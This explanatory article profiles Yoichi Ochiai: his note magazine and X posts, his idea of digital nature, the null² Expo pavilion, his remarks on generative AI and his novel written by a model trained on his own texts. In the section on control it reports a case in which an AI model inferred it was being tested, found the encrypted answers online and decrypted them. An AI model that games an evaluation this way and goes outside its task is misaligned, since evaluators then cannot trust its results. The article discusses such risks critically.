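# Yoichi Ochiai's writing on note and X about technology and AI

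## Who Ochiai is and how he publishes on note and X

Yoichi Ochiai (落合陽一, born September 1987) is a Japanese media artist, computer scientist and entrepreneur. He makes art out of electronic technology. He is a professor at the University of Tsukuba, where he directs a research centre named after his central idea, digital nature. He founded Pixie Dust Technologies, which makes devices for controlling sound and other waves. Many people in Japan know him from television.

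He also writes a great deal and publishes much of it directly to readers on note and X (formerly Twitter). On note, a Japanese platform where writers post free or paid articles and can bundle them into magazines, he has a paid magazine for his ongoing essays and reflections. He posts on X very often.

### Career

Ochiai is the son of the journalist Nobuhiko Ochiai. He earned his bachelor's degree at Tsukuba in 2011 and a master's at the University of Tokyo in 2013. He finished his doctorate there in April 2015, after two years, the fastest in his graduate school's history according to an older Pixie Dust Technologies profile. His thesis was about making graphics with computed sound fields. Tsukuba hired him that May as an assistant professor, promoted him to associate professor in 2017 and put him in charge of the digital nature centre in June 2020. He is now a full professor, with a second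 appointment at the University of Tokyo.

Ochiai still does research. In August 2026, he and several colleagues published a paper in *Physical Review Letters* on levitating objects with sound. As of September, he also had a paper due at a November conference, on an interface that users operate from inside the mouth. He also writes books for general readers. The University of Tsukuba's Japanese page, *落合 陽一*, lists six under his name from 2018 alone, including a strategy for reviving Japan and a long book about digital nature.

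Ochiai became famous through television before he was known for his ideas. In February 2017, *落合陽一はいかにして“魔法使い”になったのか？* (2017), an article on 週プレNEWS, the news site of the magazine *Weekly Playboy*, introduced him as the "modern wizard", known to variety-show audiences for his extreme fondness for gummy sweets. It added that his research, his art and his picture of the future were hard to fit into a television slot, and that the general public knew little about them. Essays on note have no such limit, so the magazine he started there gave him room that television had not, whatever his reasons for starting it.

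Sources differ on Ochiai's current title at Pixie Dust Technologies. The University of Tsukuba's Japanese page, last updated on 4 September 2026, lists him as 代表取締役会長 (representative director and chairman), but the English version, *OCHIAI Yoichi*, lists him as CEO. The World Economic Forum's undated profile, *Yoichi Ochiai*, calls him "founder and CEO". He was CEO on 4 July 2024, the date of the company's *Notice of the 7th Annual General Meeting of Shareholders* (2024), which gives him that title.

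Most likely, he moved from CEO to chairman some time after that notice and the English-language profiles have not been updated. The Japanese page is not fully reliable, since its heading gives his title as professor but its career history still lists him as an associate professor. One person can also be both chairman and CEO of a Japanese company. Chairman is therefore the better-supported title for September 2026, but it is not certain.

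Pixie Dust Technologies gives its founding date as May 2017, but the university lists Ochiai as the company's representative director from February 2015. The company raised about 6.8 billion yen over three funding rounds and about 1.9 billion more when it listed on Nasdaq in August 2023. It returned to private ownership in 2024.

### Digital nature in brief

Digital nature, also called "computational nature" (計算機自然) in Japanese, is Ochiai's name for a world where computers are so pervasive that nobody can tell the virtual from the material, or humans from machines. In *ユビキタスからディジタルネイチャーへ*, a column for the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, Ochiai (2017) placed it one stage beyond ubiquitous computing, the spread of computers into everything around us. He wrote that he had thought of the term when he needed a name for his laboratory.

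Ochiai's largest digital nature project is null², the mirrored pavilion he produced for Expo 2025 in Osaka. The name combines the programming term for a missing value with the Buddhist idea of emptiness. In his essay *万博を終えて* (2026), published in the journal *AXIES Trajectory*, Ochiai describes how visitors inside talked with 3D avatars generated from scans of their own bodies. He presents the whole building as an attempt to create a fragment of digital nature in physical space. The pavilion closed with the Expo on 13 October 2025.

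### How the paid magazine works

A magazine on note is more like a folder than a printed periodical. A writer publishes articles one at a time and then collects them under a common title. In its app listing, note says users can make magazines from articles, as well as post, read, support favourite creators, and connect through memberships with people who share an interest.

The writer decides whether each article is free. If it is not, the writer sets a price and chooses where the free part ends. Anyone can read up to that point, and the rest opens after payment. One paid article may therefore show several paragraphs for free, while another by the same person shows little more than its title.

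A writer can also sell the magazine as a whole, either for a one-time payment that covers everything in it or by monthly subscription. A subscription covers only the articles added during the months paid for, so a new subscriber who wants to follow a writer's thinking over several years has to buy the older articles separately.

Ochiai's magazine is paid, but its name, start date, price, publishing schedule and number of subscribers are unconfirmed, as is whether readers pay once or monthly. He has given a figure that allows an estimate of how much he writes on the platform.

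### How the X account works

Posts on X are free to read. An ordinary post in Japanese can have up to 140 characters, because the standard limit is 280 and X counts each Japanese character as two. Paying subscribers can write much longer posts. A post appears in the feeds of the account's followers, who can repost it to their own followers or quote it with a comment, so it may reach people who have never heard of the author.

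This also makes X a place to advertise note articles. A writer usually publishes an article on note and posts the link on X, where it appears as a small card with the article's title and picture. A reader who taps the card can read the opening for free before reaching the paywall, then stop, buy the article or subscribe to the magazine. Some people drop out at each step, and those who pay presumably already like what they have read.

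It is unconfirmed how regularly Ochiai uses X in this way, how many followers he has there, and what share of his paying readers first found him there.

### How much he writes

The best figures for Ochiai's output are his own. They appear in *1文字も書いていない？* (2026), an interview about his first novel that he gave to the Japanese culture site Real Sound in September 2026. To train an AI model to write the book, he had collected nearly everything he had ever written, about 350 million characters, which he compared to some 4,000 Japanese paperbacks. His X posts made up about 20 million of those characters and his writing on note about 25 million.

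The table lists the parts he named. The shares and paperback counts are calculated from his comparison, which works out to 87,500 characters a book.

| Text | Characters | Share of the 350 million | Equivalent in paperbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| X posts | about 20 million | 6% | 230 |
| note | about 25 million | 7% | 290 |
| Everything else he wrote himself | about 255 million | 73% | 2,900 |
| Transcripts of interviews and talks | about 30 million | 9% | 340 |

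The rows add up to 330 million, not 350 million, so he evidently rounded, and the figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude. Nobody else has the files needed to check them. He also did not separate free from paid text in the note figure, so it is only an upper limit on the size of the magazine.

The note platform opened in April 2014. If Ochiai had started on the first day, 25 million characters by September 2026 would average about 168,000 a month, or nearly two paperbacks. If he started later, the pace was faster. At the usual translation estimate of two Japanese characters per English word, the total is more than ten million English words. His writing on X would amount to over 140,000 posts if each one filled the standard 140 characters. Most people's posts are shorter, which would raise the number, while long posts from a paid account would lower it.

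X and note together hold about 45 million characters, or about 15 per cent of what Ochiai says he has written himself. The rest includes emails, messages on the chat service LINE, diary entries on the older social network mixi, files from the computer he used as a student, and about 250 academic papers.

### What each form allows, and what outsiders can check

By his count, Ochiai has written comparable amounts on note and X. On X he has room for one to three sentences, enough for an assertion, a joke or a captioned photograph, but usually too little to give a reason. On note he can define a term, change his mind partway through a piece and return to the subject a week later. Following him on X is free, and people can come across his posts there without following him. Subscribers to his note magazine pay to read his reflections, and have probably read enough of them to understand his private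 vocabulary.

An X post is short enough to quote whole, and anybody can follow the link to check the quotation. X users can also search an account by keyword and date, so it is fairly easy to find what somebody wrote about a subject in a given year, unless the author has deleted it. But a post of 140 characters may be one remark in a long exchange, or may depend on an essay that the person quoting it has never seen. This missing context matters in disputes over particular posts.

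Japanese copyright law lets people quote published work, including paywalled articles, within the bounds of fair practice, so a subscriber may quote Ochiai's paid magazine in a review or on X. But readers who haven't paid can't check the quotation against the original or see whether Ochiai qualified it later in the article. Writers on note can also revise articles after publishing them, so even a paying reader may find that the quoted sentence has changed.

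The paywall therefore seriously limits what outsiders can check. Without a subscription, a reader can confirm only that an article exists, when it appeared and how it begins. Claims about what Ochiai has not written are harder to check. To argue that he has never answered a certain criticism or considered a certain risk, someone would have to read the whole magazine first. That could take a very long time even for a subscriber, since his writing on note as a whole runs to 25 million characters.

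People who don't subscribe base their descriptions of his views on his X posts, interviews, books and columns in other people's magazines. His 2017 definition of digital nature comes from a professional society's magazine, and his account of null² from an academic journal. In pieces like these he is explaining himself to strangers, so they tend to be clearer and more settled than thinking aloud for subscribers would be. If he is more doubtful or more extreme in his subscriber magazine, people who read only his public work won't see it.

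## His recurring themes: computation as nature, art, and Japan's prospects

Ochiai has set out the main steps of his argument for digital nature in a professional magazine, academic papers and exhibition texts, so anyone can follow them without paying. He tries out parts of the argument on note, and none of the main steps depends on an X post.

### From black boxes to a new nature

In his 2017 column for the Information Processing Society of Japan, Ochiai calls the twentieth century the "century of images", because mass media dominated it, and the present one the "century of magic", after a book he published at the end of 2015. Computers are now everywhere, and they turn whatever they enter into a black box that people use without knowing how it works, much as they would use a spell.

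He expects the next stage to arrive once virtual reality, connected devices, AI and "human computation" (systems that hand some of their steps to people) have developed far enough. He expects the lines between virtual and material, and between person and program, to disappear then. The computer scientist Mark Weiser hoped for "calm technology" that stays in the background. Ochiai thinks the change will be more drastic, and that a hybrid of humans and machines will replace human-centred thinking.

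His evidence in 2017 was a list of laboratory projects. His group was using lasers and ultrasound to make images that people could feel, and working wood and metal so finely that light passed through. Other projects steered people's bodies with visual cues and electrical control of the muscles. He borrowed the physics term "phase transition" to describe how data could appear as matter at one moment and as something virtual at another. These projects are decent evidence that engineers can blur a particular boundary with particular equipment, but much weaker evidence that every boundary will disappear.

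In *デジタルネイチャー* ("Digital Nature"), published in June 2018, Ochiai extended the idea from the laboratory to the whole planet. According to *wabi and sabi by digital nature Panentheistic calculator for ecosystems*, a reader's notes in rough English, he predicts in the preface that advanced computers will cover the earth as a new ecosystem and merge with nature. The notes give the example of a driver in fog who can't see the road and steers by the navigation map. The example may be the reader's own, but it is useful. The driver still knows which is the screen and which is the road, but he now relies on the screen. This claim is more modest, and easier to believe, than the one about nobody being able to tell the difference.

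A 2020 description of his research centre at Tsukuba gives the clearest account of how digital nature evolves. Computers produce artefacts that people can hardly tell from natural things, such as a butterfly image floating in the air or a printed material. These artefacts interact with the natural environment, the results become data, and the data flows back into nature. Digital nature evolves as this feedback loop repeats. In an essay for the Tsukuba Institute for Advanced Research, Ochiai writes that a major theme of his recent work is making a cycle of this kind, between simulation and physical events, fast and automatic. One could check whether an actual system has such a loop.

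### What changed after language models

Ochiai's writing on note is looser. In *GW日記4日目* (2024), a holiday diary entry from 6 May, he wonders whether a symbol can leap beyond physics, and imagines a cloth that cracks like a plate. If symbols made that leap, he writes, the result would probably be closer to digital nature than to existing science fiction. He adds that he has more or less solved a problem that had been bothering him, and presents a "MetaMorphic Loop" in which symbols become physical things and physical things suggest new symbols.

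A language model probably wrote the long passage explaining the loop, in English and then in Japanese, because it refers to Ochiai in the third person and reads like chatbot output. He published it under his own name, so he presumably thought it worth keeping, but only the opening lines are safe to quote as his words.

Another 5,779 characters of the entry are for paying readers. The entry belongs to his magazine *落合陽一の見ている風景と考えていること* (roughly, "What Yoichi Ochiai sees and thinks about"). According to the page, a subscription costs 3,980 yen a month and includes more than 1,200 past articles.

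By May 2023, language models had become central to Ochiai's idea of digital nature. In a statement that month about a concert, he wrote that he had been talking with them morning, noon and night for about two months. He expected people to remember 2023 as an important year on the way to digital nature.

*万博を終えて*, an essay he finished on 22 December 2025, contains his boldest version of the idea that computation is nature. In it he looks back to his early floating images, which he made with particles held up by sound and with points of light from laser pulses. The images had no mass but behaved somewhat like matter, and they led him to feel that "nature is computation, and computation is nature". He calls this an intuition and does not derive it. He now defines digital nature as people, things, nature, computers and data connected, with the old structure dissolved, and he considers it an unavoidable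 future.

Magic has also acquired a second meaning. Ochiai still compares people who use phones and language models to early humans who used fire without understanding it. But he now finds the essence of magic in *sokkon* (即今), "this very moment", meaning the power to compress everything and bring it to hand at once. The two meanings are distinct, since a light switch works instantly but holds few mysteries, while an opaque automated decision can take weeks. Good teaching would dispel magic that comes from ignorance of how things work, but not magic that comes from speed.

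Ochiai's later essay also uses more religious vocabulary than the 2017 column, which has almost none. He compares computer networks to the Kegon school of Buddhism, which teaches that all things interpenetrate, and credits the comparison to his 2018 book. He writes that folk craft, Shinto's many gods and the Buddhist belief that every living thing has Buddha-nature seem to follow necessarily from digital nature. This is hard to accept, because many countries have networks and language models but haven't developed Shinto beliefs, and a Japanese artist interpreting computers would naturally draw on the traditions closest to him.

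### null² as the worked example

The World Economic Forum profile describes Ochiai as treating philosophical propositions "as things to be built", and null² is the obvious example. Ochiai (2025) explains in *null²* that the design is based on two mirrors, one outside and one inside.

The outer mirror was a metal-coated resin membrane stretched over a structure of cubes. Robotic arms deformed the membrane, bass speakers made it vibrate, and smaller devices tapped or stretched it, while cameras tracked the surroundings. As a result, the reflection of the Expo site and its visitors kept changing. The Pepsi Pavilion at Osaka's 1970 Expo also used large mirrors, but they did not move.

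Before coming to null², visitors scanned their bodies with a phone app, and a second app cloned their voices and built a conversational AI for each of them. In the mirrored theatre inside, the system chose three people at random and showed their avatars on a movable LED column about two metres high. Each avatar talked with its owner in real time while the other visitors watched. In a separate mode, visitors looked into the room from outside at artificial life forms moving across the mirrors. Ochiai estimated in May 2025 that 50,000 to 60,000 people a day came to the area and 2,000 to 3,000 got in, so most people saw only the moving exterior.

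null²'s *Explanation (Contains Spoilers)* sets out the story of the show. It opens with life forms that have no language. A timeline then runs from hunter-gatherers through farming, industry and information to digital nature, at an ever faster pace. The visitor's double asks everyone to give up their "semiotics", meaning words, symbols and the fixed ideas people have of themselves. A character called Digital Nature takes over the management of symbols from humanity. At the end, an AI version of the singer Haruo Minami, whose "Konnichiwa" (hello) song greeted visitors in 1970, sings "Sayonara" to human-centred civilisation.

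The name null² expresses the project's philosophy by pairing null, the programmer's term for a missing value, with emptiness. According to null²'s *PAVILION*, the project reinterprets null as "a space where new value can emerge". The emptiness comes from a line in the Heart Sutra, a short Buddhist scripture, which says that form is emptiness and emptiness is form. In the post-Expo essay, Ochiai replaces "emptiness" in that line with "null".

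Null in programming and emptiness in the sutra don't match very well. A null variable has nothing in it, whereas emptiness in the sutra means that existing things have no fixed nature of their own and constantly change. The pavilion's plain-language version, null²'s *THE HEART SUTRA*, describes things that "don't truly stay in one place". The moving mirror and the talking double illustrate the Buddhist idea well. The programming term adds a pun, which works only if null means "a space where new value can emerge".

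The null² pavilion was difficult to engineer, but it was built. It shows what digital nature might feel like to its designer, but it is not yet clear how other people experienced it or whether it changed how anyone thinks about themselves. Ochiai writes that measuring visitors' experience and behaviour is outside the scope of his paper, and he calls for later studies to do so.

In July 2026 Sustainable Pavilion 2025, the company behind the follow-up projects, announced a permanent theatre called null²ⁿ in its press release *横浜グリーンエクスポの前哨戦！* (2026). The theatre is due to open in Yokohama's Landmark Plaza on 14 October. A sculpture, null⁴, is to follow at the city's horticultural expo in 2027. Ochiai wrote on note in March that null⁴ would be a new work and more than a relocation of the old pavilion.

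### Is the idea too vague to test?

In *Digital Nature Revisited* (2025), Ochiai and Takashi Shimizu of Toyo University concede the main objection to "Digital Nature", that the term remains ambiguously defined and sometimes serves as a commercial buzzword. They write that some people take it for a marketing label for virtual reality or for art installations with plants and waterfalls.

A critic could go further and argue that nothing could count against the prediction, because it gives no date or threshold for when the boundary between human and machine will disappear. A chatbot that fools people would be taken as evidence that the boundary has gone, while a failure would only mean that it is about to go.

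Their best reply is that ambiguity can be "a generative force". A loose term lets artists, engineers, ecologists and scholars of indigenous thought work on a common problem before they agree on what it is. They also classify projects by whether they put humans or other things at the centre, and by whether they aim at enchantment or practical use. Each of the four combinations then divides into simulated and physical projects. A farm that uses sensors to maximise its crop is human-centred and practical, even if it is promoted as being in harmony with nature.

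That reply is good enough for a research programme, where a term is useful if it starts projects. But it can't justify the word "unavoidable", which Ochiai used in his essay a few weeks later, because a forecast has to rule out some outcomes.

Some of Ochiai's claims are also vaguer than others. Researchers can test whether people distinguish a bot from a person, or a printed material from a natural one, and they can look for the feedback loop that the centre described in 2020. Nobody knows how to test whether a network embodies Kegon Buddhism. Ochiai tends to move from testable claims to untestable ones without saying so, which makes a successful demonstration seem to support the whole philosophy.

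null² doesn't fit easily into their own scheme. The show is a farewell to human-centred civilisation, but its main attraction is the visitor's own face, body and voice, so it seems to belong among the human-centred, enchanted works.

Ochiai and Shimizu also warn of "techno-occultism", in which people revere computers as oracles and forget the servers, labour and corporate interests behind them. In the null² script, Digital Nature answers questions about the origin of time and promises anxious visitors, "I will remember your childlike heart". This comes very close to the danger Ochiai describes, though he may have meant it as poetry or as something for visitors to resist.

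### Mingei and tea

Ochiai looks to mingei for what is left for objects if computers can copy and generate almost anything. Mingei is the Japanese folk-craft tradition, championed by the philosopher Sōetsu Yanagi, that values everyday things by anonymous makers. In *Artist Statement*, Ochiai calls media art the "vernacular" mingei of digital nature, meaning the local craft of a world full of computers. He also describes a longing for mass and asks what cannot become data. That question is hard to reconcile with his claim that nature is computation. If something in a tea bowl cannot be converted into data, nature and computation are not equivalent, or at least not in a way that would help anyone make the bowl.

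He works on this question through tea. His text for the 2024 exhibition null-an presents a tea room made of lenses, deforming mirrors and speakers, which turns the noise and scenery of the city into part of the work. He thinks of a tea room as a place where people handle utensils and so absorb the ethics and norms "imprinted" in physical things. For example, a guest learns to hold a heavy, hot bowl with both hands without being told.

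The same text traces the interest back to a permanent exhibition at Miraikan, Tokyo's science museum, which he began preparing in 2017 and which opened in 2019. It placed a tea bowl by the sixteenth Kichizaemon, head of a famous line of potters, beside a metal print that copied its weight and shape, and raised the question of whether an aura can reside in the digital. This is perhaps the closest of his works to an experiment, because it holds weight and shape fixed and invites people to say what is missing.

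Later pieces were more playful. In 2021 he reinterpreted Tai-an, a tea room that is a national treasure, by making a tea room from the leftover plastic frames of model kits. For a 2025 work he described a tea room's alcove as a user interface, with the scroll, flower and vessel as its protocol. The tea room at null² had a golden robotic arm, in homage to the golden tea room of the sixteenth-century ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi.

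Gold, robots and a pavilion by a famous artist have little in common with the work of an anonymous village potter. Ochiai seems aware of the problem, since in the null-an text he contrasts "social sculpture", which bears a name, with mingei, which does not, and on his own page about null² he calls an artist's making of a pavilion social sculpture. He makes a better case for the comparison in the post-Expo essay. As the lines between creator and user, or composer and DJ, grow faint, he sees a culture forming in which makers, audiences and computers mix, which he calls "techno-mingei". The name would be fair if many people made small things with shared tools and few of them cared who got the credit.

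He also gives a practical reason in a statement for his fourth show at a folk-craft museum in Takayama. He says media artists tend to have weak motifs because new technology drives so much of their work. Each exhibition at the museum gave him a year to look for stronger ones, and he thinks his motifs might have stayed thin otherwise.

### Japan as a fermenting culture

Ochiai's hopes for Japan draw on the same traditions. *The New Japan Islands* (Ochiai, 2019), the concept text for an exhibition he directed, starts from disappointment with the internet, which was supposed to bring decentralisation but produced filter bubbles and concentrated control of data. He argues that something better can develop where digital infrastructure is established. In Japan, he writes, food, digital culture and subcultures mix and produce new forms, much as microbes ferment food. He calls the result a "Digitally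 Fermenting Landscape" and wants people to welcome its chaos.

He pairs this with a "0th Industrial Revolution". He writes that earlier industrial revolutions brought environmental destruction because people approved of material wealth unconditionally, and that the pursuit of scale and efficiency led to monopoly. He wants less central control and mass production, more autonomy for people and organisations, and a "Nostalgic Future" that draws on craft and buildings designed to age.

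Ochiai's fermentation metaphor is cheerful, but microbes also make food rot. The hard part of brewing is telling fermentation from rot and controlling the conditions. Ochiai doesn't explain who would do this for a culture, or how anyone would notice that it had gone bad.

He was more concrete in a written opinion for the economy ministry's working group on the Osaka Expo. It is undated but mentions the Reiwa era, so he wrote it in April 2019 or later. He wanted the Expo to show "growth design" for a society with few births and many old people, under the label "Blade Runner in the Valley of the Wind". The label combines a film about artificial humans in a giant city with Hayao Miyazaki's story of a small farming community, so he presumably meant advanced technology in thinly populated places. He also asked the government to use the Expo as a social experiment and reconsider every restriction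 on technology, citing road traffic law as an example. He listed consulting firms and unnecessary partnerships between universities and industry as things to avoid.

In this opinion, he treats an ageing population as a condition to design for and says nothing about raising the birth rate. The opinion is also hard to reconcile with the exhibition text, where he wants to break through the limits of growth-oriented thinking. Perhaps he means a different kind of growth, since he also wants value to shift from hardware to software and a society where making one more copy costs nothing. But an ageing country needs nurses, builders and drivers, and free copies of software don't replace them unless automation also works in the physical world.

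His book on Japan's prospects is *日本再興戦略* (*Nihon Saikō Senryaku*, "Japan Revival Strategy"), published on 31 January 2018. People often credit it with the argument that a shrinking population is an opportunity because a country short of workers will resist automation less, but that attribution is unconfirmed. The argument is plausible, since fewer people stand to lose their jobs to machines when employers can't fill those jobs anyway. It explains why Japan might accept automation, but not why the machines would be good enough to do the work.

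## What he says about generative AI, and the novel he trained a model to write

Ochiai made his fullest recent statement about generative AI on his talk show, Weekly Ochiai, rather than on note or X. He was interviewing Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, in English in March 2026. No note essay or X post setting out his views on AI timelines, risk or regulation is confirmed. He has probably discussed these subjects in his paid magazine, given its size, but this section relies on what he said or published elsewhere.

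### People as the bottleneck

Ochiai opened the show by complaining that journals and conferences send him so many papers to review that he thinks AI must be writing them, and that there are too few human reviewers to keep up. On GitHub, where programmers share code, people receive more proposed changes than they can check, so they leave the checking to AI. AI also composes more music than anyone has time to hear. He said that over the last ten years people could still review what other people made, but that it now takes AI to review AI and "humans are becoming the bottleneck".

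His examples aren't equally serious. Nobody has to hear all the music, and there was already more than anyone could hear in a lifetime, but somebody will rely on the papers and code. Having AI review them helps only if the reviewing model catches mistakes that the writing model missed. If both miss the same error, it goes through with a favourable review.

By March the selecting had stalled, but seven months earlier he had made the human part sound easier. A diagram he drew for the Tsukuba Institute for Advanced Research's *A Fulfilling Life in Harmony with Digital Nature*, based on an interview of 26 August 2025, shows society moving from people making things together with machines to AI machines carrying out designs on their own while people select from the results.

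Tang didn't accept that people should try to keep up. If Tang sent a robot to the gym to lift weights, the robot would top the leaderboard, but Tang would grow no muscle and would lose the company of friends. Ochiai agreed, saying that he often DJs with AI music and that the dancing is what matters. Valuing the activity over the output works for dancing, but it is less help to a journal editor, who needs to know whether the paper is right.

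### Work and money

In 2018, before the current models existed, Ochiai gave a lecture on how to live in the age of "super AI". According to notes that nishio published as *White collar workers are agrarian*, he compared office workers to farmers, who do assigned tasks for a future reward and find it stressful. He reportedly said that festivals relieve some of the stress, but the real cure is to "hunt bears" with AI as the weapon, meaning to use AI to earn money from something you love, perhaps as a second job that costs almost nothing to expand.

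The bears come from the matagi, the traditional hunters of northern Japan. Ochiai returned to them in his December 2025 essay, *万博を終えて*, and in a book, *Matagi Drive* (2026). The essay describes people who belong to a farming society but take on their own vocabulary and beliefs when they go into the winter mountains. Their tie to farming makes the advice more sensible but also limits it. The matagi could hunt partly because they had a farming village to come home to, and a country still needs some people to farm.

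Yasuo Tanabe took Ochiai's ideas about jobs as practical proposals. His 2019 paper, *ＡＩ、ＩｏＴ時代の雇用大ミスマッチにどう対応するか*, responds to Ochiai's book *Digital Nature* and discusses the mismatch between the workers Japan will have and the ones it will need. Tanabe quotes a forecast by the Mitsubishi Research Institute that by 2030 Japan would have too many production and clerical workers and 1.7 million too few professionals. But the people Ochiai talked about in 2026, who review papers, write code and compose music, are mostly professionals. He told Tang that coding is a kind of manufacturing and will be automated. If he is right, retraining clerks as programmers is a poor way to fix the mismatch.

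He mostly asked questions about money. He brought up the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality grows when the return on capital exceeds economic growth. He suggested that AI might work against this because everyone can now use much the same models. He said $300 is enough for him to build almost anything that runs on a screen. He asked Tang whether redistribution such as a basic income would follow, since free AI agent software is already a kind of distribution.

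Cheap access doesn't really address Piketty's argument, which is about who owns capital. Someone who rents a model for $300 can make more things, but so can all their competitors, and the rent goes to the owners of the data centres. Tang answered by comparing access to AI with broadband, which Taiwan treats as a right, but didn't settle whether anyone would receive an income.

### Forecasts that can be checked

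In his 2017 column, Ochiai predicted that people would soon be unable to tell a person from a program, and for written conversation he was right. Nine years later he told Tang that spam bots had been "just a spam bot" two years before and were now very intelligent. He said that when he releases something on GitHub, sometimes only a bot understands it. He also described "humanizers", tools that reverse Wikipedia's guidelines for spotting AI-written text so that AI text passes as human.

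The other half of that forecast, about virtual and material things, hasn't come true. A chatbot can pass for a colleague in an email, but outside special installations, people can still tell a virtual object from a material one.

His forecast about science was riskier because it had a deadline. In March 2026 he said he was confident that "automatic research or automatic science" would start that year or the next. He was right about mathematics, where AI systems were producing major proofs with little human help by the autumn. But he was asking Tang about agents "working in the laboratory", which mathematical proofs don't require. For experiments with physical materials, the deadline is the end of 2027.

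Ochiai said the cost of using highly intelligent models was falling by a factor of as much as 900 a year. At that rate, work that cost $300 would cost 33 cents a year later, so the figure can describe at most a few tasks. He is more convincing when he says AI companies are in an "all-pay auction", where every bidder pays the full bid and only the winner gets the prize. This would explain why they keep spending on models that may never earn the money back.

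### What he says about control

Ochiai says little about AI safety in the sense of keeping powerful systems under human control. Tang raised most of the safety points on Weekly Ochiai, including the case of an Anthropic model that inferred it was being tested, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them. Tang argued that a system built to maximise a score can treat any harm along the way as justified.

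Ochiai answered by comparing AI to fermentation. People who make sake or cheese don't control the molecules or the genes, he said. "We control the environment itself, but we cannot control each agent." He thinks people should live with AI the same way, by preparing good surroundings and letting the agents work on their own.

This is a reasonable position on control where millions of agents interact and nobody can inspect them all. But yeast doesn't know what the brewer wants or look for a way out of the barrel. The model in Tang's story did something close to that when it went outside its assigned task to get the answers. Shaping the environment is a weak safeguard against a system that can study it, and Ochiai didn't address this difference between yeast and such a system. Tang later described AI that improves itself until its course runs out of control, and Ochiai's next question was the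 one about Piketty.

He was more worried about what AI does to public life. He said AI can make up stories and even religions, and that finding a way to steer it towards non-fiction would be key for the next five or ten years. He asked how to protect children from false information. He also argued that defenders against cyberattacks need AI agents because the attackers have them.

He said almost nothing about regulation. When Tang explained that Taiwan makes platforms liable for losses from scam advertisements they fail to remove, he said it sounded great. That is mild support for one rule about social media, and he had earlier advised the economy ministry to reconsider every restriction on technology for the Expo. We can't tell from either remark what he thinks governments should require of companies that train AI models.

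### OchyAI, the chatbot about Ochiai

Tang mentioned using small, personally trained models to draft emails, and Ochiai said he did almost the same thing, distilling his calendars, emails, articles and papers into an "essence or soup". He didn't mention a novel, but by then he had spent about a month training a model to write one.

OchyAI, an earlier and much simpler machine version of him, is listed in directories of custom chatbots. theee-ai's *ochyaiNote*, a directory page for a related writing tool, gives the tool's purpose as "Conveying Ochiai's Art, Research, and Philosophy". OchyAI's creator is unconfirmed. The name is a pun on "ochyai", Ochiai's handle on X, but a fan could also have come up with it.

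In a sample conversation, *Digital Nature and Its Significance*, a user asks OchyAI what digital nature is. Its answer mentions a video installation in which everything melts and changes, the 1970s fashion for combining physics with Eastern philosophy, and the idea that photosynthesis and DNA already have something digital about them. When asked to answer in Japanese, it gives much the same response. Both versions end with a numbered source mark of the kind a chatbot adds after looking something up in documents supplied by its builder. Which documents these were, and whether they included his note articles or X posts, is also unconfirmed.

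OchyAI calls him "Ochiai" throughout and sounds like a museum guide. A chatbot that looks things up can repeat his opinions without writing the way he does, and he needed his own style for a novel.

### How he made the novel

Cross Media Publishing released *すべては計算でできている* (*Subete wa Keisan de Dekite Iru*, "Everything Is Made of Computation") on 18 September 2026. In the book, Shinichi Miwa, a 29-year-old systems engineer, talks with an AI that calls itself Negi, after a rank of Shinto priest. They discuss unfair treatment at work, jealousy, marriage, his parents and the death of someone important to him. The book treats a human being as a computing device with a brain and a body.

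Ochiai told Real Sound that he had written fiction as a student but had no time for it as an adult. When the literary magazine *Bungakukai* gave him a serial, it turned into essays. He thinks his prose is distinctive, and he had been wondering what would happen if he turned it into literature when an editor asked him for a novel. He likes fiction for its "texture", meaning words that are pleasant to read even when they don't mean much. He ranks music first for this, then poetry and haiku, then novels.

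He started with the harness (the tools and rules around a model that let it carry out a long job) and the loop (the order in which it drafts, checks and repeats its work). He ran this several times and disliked the results. The narration was flat and the writing had little literary novelty.

A better harness might not fix this. It can make a model reread chapter two before it writes chapter nine, or send a weak scene back for another try, but the same model writes the new version with the same habits. If its normal prose is flat, the tenth draft may have a tidier plot but equally flat prose.

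So he also trained the model further. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. In further training, the developer gives it passages from a chosen collection and adjusts its internal numbers to make it more likely to predict the text that actually comes next. With enough text by one person, the model learns to write with that person's habits without being told to imitate them. Ochiai worked on this from February. The early versions were no good, but around July the writing suddenly improved. He rebuilt the harness to suit the new model, and the book was in shops about two months later.

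It is unconfirmed which model he started from and whether he kept the same one throughout. Moving to a stronger base model could have produced some of the July improvement.

### Why emails worked better than books

X and note together supplied only about 13 per cent of the 350 million characters in the final collection used to train the model.

Ochiai found that training a model on books alone gave him something like a parody, though he says people often assume a few dozen books are enough for a writer to reproduce their own style. His academic papers didn't help either, because papers follow a set form and no amount of them brings out a personality. The writing improved sharply after he added speech and personal text, including emails, old diaries and student files, which were also the hardest material to collect.

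His explanation for the papers is convincing. He doesn't really explain the books, but the likely reason is that they are mostly about his public subjects and he has polished them for strangers. A model trained on them would pick up the same favourite terms and grand comparisons that a parodist would. It would learn little about how he grumbles about a meeting or apologises for being late. The novel is about jealousy and parents, so it needs that sort of sentence, and because much of it is conversation, training on his speech would help too.

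A simpler explanation, though, is that the books alone may have been too little data. Thirty books of ordinary paperback length come to about 2.6 million characters, less than 1 per cent of what he finally used, and he says that a half-hearted amount of data brings out no individuality at all. The emails and transcripts added both a different kind of writing and a lot more of it, so either change could have made the difference. He could separate the two effects by training one model on 2.6 million characters of books and another on 2.6 million characters of email, then asking people who know him which one sounds right.

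Private messages also contain information about other people. Even if he kept only his own side of each exchange, his replies would mention friends' news and colleagues' problems, and a model can repeat details from its training data. How he dealt with this is unconfirmed.

### Who wrote it?

Ochiai told Real Sound, "I didn't write a single character myself." AI also revised the first draft and wrote the afterword. For the cover, it generated motifs, turned them into materials with texture and reflections, and lit them in Unreal Engine, a program for making 3D scenes. Ochiai's rule was not to edit the text or directly tell the AI to fix a particular passage. He said that if a person corrected it, the book would no longer be "made of computation".

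The rule still let him reject a draft, change the training data, rebuild the harness and decide when the result was good enough, and he did at least the first three. He could still claim the book as his own because he controlled the environment, even though he left each sentence alone. This is very close to what he had told Tang about fermentation.

But a novelist usually chooses the sentences as well. If a reader asks why Miwa says one thing to Negi and not another, Ochiai can explain the system that produced the line and why he kept it, but not what he meant by it, because he didn't write it. It is fair to call him the author if that means he is responsible for the book, but misleading if readers think he composed the prose. To his credit, he has been open about the difference.

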